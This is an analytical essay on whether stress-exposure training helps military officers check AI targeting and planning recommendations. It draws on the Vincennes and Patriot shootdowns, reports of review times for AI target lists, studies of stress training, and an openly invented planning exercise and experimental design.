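The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending the kind of transponder signal airliners use. But crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The investigators thought this might have been "scenario fulfillment", in which stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

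Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner, which goes a little further than the investigation did. Aegis supplied largely correct data, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was. The case is therefore better evidence of how people under attack read a screen than of whether they accept a machine's recommendation.

Factors other than stress could also explain the mistake. One crew member reported a military transponder signal, which may have come from an aircraft on the ground at the airport. Intelligence had led the crew to expect F-14s there, and the airliner did not answer radio warnings. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from smaller screens and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A calm crew with the same expectations and displays might have made the same mistake.

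The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship. This is the closest comparison available, but it is weak because Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and the two ships also had different crews, equipment and positions. Nobody had measured how well the Vincennes crew used the system's data in calm conditions, so there is no known training benefit to compare with their performance in the fight.

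### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The opposite error occurred in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two allied aircraft, first a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18. The Tornado's two crewmen and the F/A-18's pilot died.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was coming for them, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. According to the board, the crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms.

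In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had operated largely automatically in the Iraq war and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had prepared for, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 allied flights. If a system misidentified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong.

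The Patriot crews had learned to trust the system, and they trusted it under threat. Their training may have held up under stress, and the problem was what it had taught them. People sometimes cite the case as proof that good habits collapse under pressure, but this explanation fits it better. A course that increases commission errors does more harm if its effects persist under stress.

Even this reading is uncertain, because an untrained or sceptical crew with a minute to decide and no way of seeing the aircraft might also have fired. The British board criticised the classification rules as too broad and found that the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited the crew's picture of the surrounding airspace. The task force also found serious problems with the system for identifying friendly aircraft. Better training might have prompted the crew to question the warning,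 but they would still have lacked the information they needed to check it.

Both disasters also come from a biased sample. Investigators examine the rare engagements that go badly wrong, not those in which a frightened crew correctly rejects a false alarm. Without knowing how often crews get it right, no one can estimate how often trained people fail under threat.

### How fast do people review AI targets today?

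Current campaigns could in principle provide better evidence, because digital systems can record when a recommendation appears and when someone approves it. But no military seems to have published these times. Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 show that armed forces use these systems, but contain little detail about how carefully staff review the output. Kane and Chaudhry's account of Claude's use in the war with Iran doesn't show how long anyone spent on a recommendation. Hay notes that Israel has used Habsora, a system that rapidly generates lists of targets with colour-coded estimates of civilian harm, but he gives no review times either. The critics at the September hearing in Washington did not support their warnings with measurements.

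The best-known figure is an allegation from April 2024, when an anonymous Israeli intelligence officer told *+972 Magazine* of spending about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza. The officer said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied relying on a machine in this way and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. No public record of review times settles the dispute.

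Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that stress undid anyone's training. According to the same report, commanders had approved use of the system's lists without requiring a thorough check, after a sample suggested the lists were right about 90% of the time. If that is true, short reviews were policy, and a rested, unhurried officer might have kept reviews just as short.

Blame can have a similar effect. Hay points out that a commander who follows his own judgment and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can say he used the most advanced tool available. By the simple cost rule, this makes checking less worthwhile for the officer, though the harm to civilians stays the same. Officers might then check carefully on a course, where the instructor rewards them for catching errors, and stop in the field, where nobody rewards them for it. That would look like a failure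 under stress, but more realistic training wouldn't fix it.

Review times also mean little unless we know what the check involves. Twenty seconds may be enough to compare a vehicle with a clear image from a second sensor, but it is not enough to establish from phone records and surveillance reports whether a man belongs to an armed group. To test whether its training holds up under pressure, a military could compare the same staff's reviews of similarly difficult cases on quiet and busy days, then have a separate team re-examine a random sample of the cases they approved and rejected.

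## Does training under stress help?

Practising under stress usually helps people shoot, fly and play sport better under stress, at least when researchers test them soon afterwards. None of the studies behind that conclusion trained people to check an aid's advice, and no other published study seems to have either. Stress training could make checks faster and harder to disrupt. But hurried practice with an aid that is nearly always right could teach people to accept whatever it recommends.

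### How the training works

Stress-exposure training grew out of stress inoculation, which psychologists developed in the early 1970s to treat phobias. Like a vaccine, stress inoculation exposes people to a manageable amount of stress so that they can cope with more later. Therapists typically worked with one client at a time to relieve anxiety, anger or pain. In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston adapted the method for people who have to do a job well under stress. They kept its three phases but let the content vary with the job.

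In the first phase, trainees learn what conditions to expect, how stress feels and which mistakes it tends to cause. An instructor might warn the officer in the command post that news of incoming drones will pull attention away from the second sensor. A racing heart is less distracting to someone who expects it, and trainees can watch for errors they know about. Driskell and Johnston cite research on Second World War aircrews, who showed much weaker stress reactions when they had been given information about air attacks beforehand.

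The second phase teaches skills for working under stress, such as controlled breathing, refocusing on the task, and deciding which task to do first. The officer might learn a short routine of opening the second sensor and saying what it shows before accepting or rejecting the identification.

In the third phase, trainees practise the job while the instructor gradually adds the stressors they will meet in real work. Driskell and Johnston cite a study by Keinan which found that stress training works only if trainees gain some sense of mastery. A course that simply overwhelms people may teach them that they can't cope.

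Harsh training counts as stress-exposure training only if it also teaches people skills for managing stress. In its review, RAND found that the US Air Force gave its battlefield airmen plenty of practice under stress but taught them these skills much less consistently.

### Why calm practice usually comes first

The psychologists Friedland and Keinan compared five ways of training people to detect targets, all taking the same total time. McClernon (2009) describes the results in *Stress Effects on Transfer from Virtual Environment Flight Training*. On a stressful final test, people who had only practised calmly did worst, and those who had practised under stress from the start also did rather poorly. People did best when they learned the task calmly and then practised it under stress. Learning the task calmly and getting used to the stress separately wasn't enough.

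Friedland and Keinan also found that gradually increasing the stress worked better than keeping it constant, but only if trainees knew how bad it would get. The stress came from electric shocks, and trainees who didn't know the upper limit tended to become helpless. When the final test was calm, stress training was no better than ordinary training and sometimes worse. A staff that works mostly in quiet conditions could therefore perform worse if it trained mainly under stress.

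The same training may not suit everyone. In another of their experiments, 297 infantrymen moved along a trench shooting at targets, and half of them believed during training that live rounds were passing overhead. On the later stressful test, soldiers who had started out confident that they would not get hurt in dangerous situations benefited most from the stressful training.

### What stress training has improved

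*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies with a total of 1,837 participants. It reported effects as correlations. The last column below converts these into differences in standard deviations between trained and untrained people, assuming groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Comparisons | Correlation | Approximate difference |
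|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about the task | 19 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| General anxiety at the time | 40 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.6 means that the average trained person does better than about 73% of untrained people. That is a useful gain, but the training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance. More sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance any further.

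The benefits depended on the kind of practice. Imagining a stressful situation reduced anxiety about the task more than acting it out did (0.61 against 0.27), but acting it out improved performance much more (0.48 against 0.16). An army that judged its courses by how calm trainees felt afterwards could therefore choose the method that improves performance less.

Smaller groups performed better after training. Saunders and colleagues fitted a line to this relationship, and the line predicts no benefit to performance in a group of 15. The exact number means little with only 11 comparisons, but the trend is a reason not to assume that a large class of officers would gain as much as a small team.

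These 11 comparisons also have limitations as evidence. In nine of them, the untrained group had no contact with the researchers during the training period, so some of the benefit could have come from extra attention or practice. Only one comparison took place outside a laboratory. Saunders and colleagues also could not test whether raising the stress step by step helps, because too few of the 37 studies did so, although graded practice is supposed to be central to the method.

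Low, Sandercock and colleagues, in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, offer a fairer comparison, because the control groups practised the same skills for as long but without the pressure. They combined 14 studies with 394 participants in total, ten on sport and four on police shooting. Trainers created pressure with prize money, forfeits, coaches who watched or opponents who fired back. On later tests under pressure, the pressure-trained groups did better by 0.85 standard deviations, or by 0.67 without one study that had an unusually large effect (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.94). In one golf experiment with a typical effect, the pressure-trained group sank about 2.5 more putts out of 25 than the control group.

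Novices gained about as much as experienced people, so trainees may not need to fully master a skill before practising it under pressure. This is slightly at odds with Friedland and Keinan's results, but learning to putt is probably easier to combine with stress than learning a new detection task.

### From a bucket of ice water to a real aircraft

The flight experiments at the US Naval Postgraduate School come closer to military work. In the first, McClernon taught 20 people to make turns and altitude changes in a simulator. Half of them also practised with one foot in ice water, and all 20 then took a test with a foot in the water. In the main analysis, the stress-trained group flew more accurately in all 16 comparisons, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The test used the same stressor as the training, so the group may simply have got used to the cold water.

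The second experiment dealt with that problem by testing people in a real aircraft. McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, trained 30 people who had never flown. Half spent five minutes with a foot in ice water while hearing advice to breathe normally, focus on the task and watch their flight targets. They then practised in the simulator for ten minutes with the foot still in the water. The others had the same simulator practice without the ice water. Soon afterwards, each person flew a light aircraft by its instruments for 15 minutes beside a flight instructor who didn't know which training they had received.

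The stress-trained group flew more smoothly and received better ratings, by about one standard deviation on each measure. That is a large effect for 15 minutes with a foot in ice water. But with only 15 people per group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.7 standard deviations. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the ice water from that of the advice.

The two groups reported similar stress during the flight. Low and colleagues describe a similar result among dart players, who stayed anxious after pressure training but threw better. People may learn to work while anxious without becoming any calmer. Relaxation training, by contrast, reliably makes people feel less anxious, but its effect on their performance is unclear, according to Driskell and Mullen (1995) in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*.

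McClernon's third experiment compared people who had only practised calmly in a simulator with 12 others who had not practised at all. In the real aircraft, those with calm practice held their heading more steadily, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other flight measures or in their instructors' ratings. Together, the flights suggest that calm practice did little for people in a stressful cockpit and that practice under stress did more, as advocates of stress training would predict. But the 12 people without practice were the last to volunteer, so they may have differed from the others. Also, nobody flew the aircraft in calm conditions, so the calm practice may have helped little because 40 minutes in a basic simulator teaches very little, whether or not the flight is stressful.

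### Does it carry over, and does it last?

An army can't rehearse every danger, so training needs to help with unfamiliar ones. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, trained people to do a laboratory task under one kind of stress. The gains held when they later faced a new stressor and when they did a new task. McClernon and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since the stress of flying a real aircraft differs from that of standing in ice water.

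This result is more encouraging than the Berlin experiments, in which trainees who had learned to spot one kind of failure in an aid were no better at spotting another. The two findings could both be true if ways of coping with stress apply to many tasks, while knowing how a particular aid fails helps only with that kind of failure. An officer would then need one course on coping with stress, plus practice with each important way the AI can go wrong.

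Much less is known about how long the benefits last. McClernon and colleagues tested people on the same day as the training. Only one of the 14 studies that Low and colleagues analysed tested people again later, and almost none measured performance in real competition or police work. Research on overlearning, or practising a skill beyond proficiency, gives a rough idea. Driskell and Mullen report that its benefit for memory fades after five or six weeks, so they recommend refreshers every three or four weeks. Mental skills fade faster than physical ones, so the ability to check advice will probably need refreshing sooner than physical skills do.

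Some results have been disappointing. RAND describes a study in which a course based on stress inoculation did not raise graduation rates from Air Force basic training. The recruits had all been referred for psychological evaluation, and more than half of those discharged left for medical reasons, so the course may have had little chance to help. In Low and colleagues' analysis, the three studies with more than five training sessions showed the smallest average benefit, and the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or harmful.

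The US Army has used stress-exposure training with whole squads. *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training* (Johnston and Patton, 2022) examined whether squads on a three-day course showed resilient reactions to stress and positive attitudes towards their team. Both are reasonable goals, but a squad that achieves them can still accept a wrong identification.

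### Would it help people check an AI's advice?

There are decent reasons to think that training under stress would help officers check AI advice. Flying by instruments involves reading a display, comparing it with a target and correcting any difference, which is much closer to checking an AI's output than putting a golf ball is. One of the studies in Low and colleagues' analysis trained elite athletes' anticipation judgments, so the evidence covers judgment as well as physical technique. If stressed officers skip or botch checks because fear distracts them, practising while afraid should help, and practice also makes checks faster.

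But golfers can see the ball miss the hole, and novice pilots can see the heading drift. An officer who accepts a wrong identification usually sees nothing wrong, and may not learn of the mistake for days, if ever. Practice without feedback could make the officer faster and more confident but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Good performance is also harder to define than in marksmanship, where the aim is to hit the target under any conditions, because how thoroughly an officer should check a recommendation depends on the conditions. RAND cites research showing that, under severe time pressure, people can do better if they learn to decide quickly after considering only a few options and some of the information. An effective course might therefore teach staff to check less, which could be right when a missile is on its way.

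The biggest risk comes from the aid's usual accuracy. Suppose the AI gets 38 of 40 identifications right in a hurried exercise. A trainee who accepts them all scores 38. Another trainee checks them all, catching 80% of the wrong ones but mistakenly overturning 5% of the right ones. On average, that trainee gains 1.6 correct decisions and loses 1.9, for a score of 37.7, and also finishes later. If the instructor counts correct answers and rewards speed, trainees learn not to check.

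Scoring by harm changes this. If accepting a wrong identification is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the trainee who accepts everything does 20 units of harm. The trainee who checks everything does 5.9 units, with 4 from wrong identifications accepted and 1.9 from right ones rejected. So before the exercise starts, the instructor has to decide how bad each kind of error is.

An experiment by Prather in 1971, which McClernon describes, suggests that pilots learned to judge distance better by making mistakes than by following a cue that was never wrong. The pilots practised judging their distance from a target on simulated strafing runs. Some judged for themselves and received an electric shock when they were wrong, while others had a light that came on at the correct distance. Both groups then practised with the shocks. On the final tests, the pilots who had first learned without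 the light did better, both with and without stress. However, the light was not an AI adviser, and the shocks mixed stress with feedback.

Adding many more wrong recommendations to the training would give trainees errors to catch, but it could make them too suspicious of the AI afterwards. Trainees who have spent a week with an AI that errs 30% of the time may reject a lot of good advice from one that errs 2% of the time. Instructors could tell trainees that the error rate is inflated, and finish the course with a long session at the real rate.

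### An exercise for a planning staff

Suppose a staff of ten uses an AI system that recommends routes for supply convoys. The planners can check its claims against a register of bridges, recent drone images and patrol reports. The exercise below is invented but applies the findings above.

The planners start in calm conditions. They learn which source can confirm or refute each kind of claim, and practise without a time limit. Some of the AI's routes cross a bridge too weak for the trucks, some are based on a week-old image, and some don't account for a patrol report about mines. The planners move on only once they catch nearly all of these errors and accept nearly all the good routes.

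On the second day, the instructor explains how time pressure affects checking, then gives the planners ten minutes per route, then seven, then five. They know from the start that five minutes is the shortest limit they will face. That limit has to give a practised planner enough time for the essential checks, because otherwise everyone would have to guess or accept the AI's advice unchecked.

The following week, the planners get up at 7 a.m. and work until 4 a.m. the next day. They have no deadline for the first part of the night shift, so that the instructor can see what tiredness does by itself. The five-minute limit then returns. Afterwards they sleep before driving or going back on duty.

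In each session, every planner receives 20 recommendations, 6 wrong and 14 right, in random order. During practice, the instructor reveals after each decision whether the AI was right and what the evidence showed. A planner who rejects a good route is told what harm that would have caused, such as a unit running short of fuel. Otherwise planners might learn that rejecting is always safe. In the scored sessions, planners get feedback only at the end, so that they can't learn from an early mistake what to look for.

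The invented results below are for all ten planners. The harm score is 5 points for each wrong route accepted plus 1 point for each good route rejected.

| Scored session | Wrong routes accepted (of 60) | Good routes rejected (of 140) | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, after practice | 6 | 14 | 44 |
| Five-minute limit, first attempt | 21 | 21 | 126 |
| Five-minute limit, after practice | 12 | 17 | 77 |
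| Night shift, no deadline | 9 | 35 | 80 |

The last two scores are nearly equal, but they reflect different problems. Under the deadline, planners mostly let errors through, so they need more time or a faster way to check the most important claims. At night, they reject a quarter of the good routes. Showing them how many good routes they turned down might help, as might having a rested colleague review the rejections.

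The instructor should also ask planners what they found in the sources they opened, as the Berlin researchers did.

The exercise can help a staff find its weak points, but it can't prove that stress training works. Another day of calm practice might have produced the same improvement, from 126 to 77.

### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would randomly assign people to no training, calm training or stress training. The two courses would be the same length and use the same cases, planted errors and feedback. Half of each group would then take a calm test and the other half a stressful one, making six groups.

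The stressful test should include a stressor that wasn't in the course, so that familiarity with a particular countdown or noise can't explain the result. A second test three months later would show whether the benefit lasts. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different stressors.

The invented figures below show how often people would accept wrong advice if each of three views were correct. The results of the calm test are the same under all three.

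| Training | Calm test | Stressed, if calm training is enough | Stressed, if only stress training holds up | Stressed, if hurried practice teaches acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Calm | 15% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Under stress | 15% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

In the first case, armies could skip stress training, because calm training keeps its full benefit. In the second, calm training keeps only a fifth of its benefit, so stress training is clearly worthwhile. In the third, stress training produces worse results than an equal amount of calm practice.

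Researchers would need the same table for correct advice that people reject, so that they don't mistake suspicion for judgment. They should also look closely at the calm test, because Friedland and Keinan found that stress training can make people perform worse when there is no stress.

The experiment would be large but possible. If each person sees one wrong recommendation, it needs about 290 people per group to reliably distinguish a 20% error rate from a 30% one. If each person sees six and gets no feedback until the end, about 120 per group might be enough, depending on how consistent people's errors are. A military college could reach that number over a few years by building the experiment into its existing courses.

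### Protections that don't depend on training

A commander can also change the conditions in which people work. RAND distinguishes reducing exposure to stress from training people to cope with it, and notes that exposure is hard to reduce in combat. But a commander usually has more control over a planning staff's shifts and workload than over a firefight.

Sometimes training can't solve the problem because the workload is too high. If 60 identifications arrive each hour and a proper check takes 90 seconds, checking them all takes 90 minutes. Even if training cut the check to a minute, one officer would have no time for anything else. The unit would need a second officer, a slower queue, or a rule that reserves full checks for identifications that could lead to a strike.

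A second reader can catch mistakes whether or not the first was well trained. If each of two officers accepts 20% of wrong advice and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both accept the same wrong advice only 4% of the time. In practice, they will tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of the AI's errors are obvious, so that nobody accepts them, while each officer accepts 40% of the subtle ones. Each officer still accepts 20% of the errors overall, but 8% are now accepted by both, twice as many as if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes will overlap even more if the second officer sees the first one's answer, or if both start from the AI's mark.

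A second reader also increases the chance of rejecting good advice. If either officer can block an identification and each rejects 10% of the correct ones, together they will reject up to 19%. A third person could settle disagreements, but that takes more time and staff. Using a second reader is therefore better suited to planned strikes than to incoming missiles, where a delay could be fatal.

Protected sleep should help people notice when a once-reliable aid has changed and keep up with their other tasks, though it may not sharply reduce how often they accept bad advice. Its benefits, unlike those of training, don't depend on people remembering a course they took months ago. But it takes people off the roster, and a unit that covers their absence by giving everyone else longer queues may only replace fatigue with overload.

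These protections are hardest to provide at a small outpost, where one tired officer may be alone with the system at night. Stress training could matter most there, along with a rule set in advance about which recommendations the officer may accept without calling someone else.
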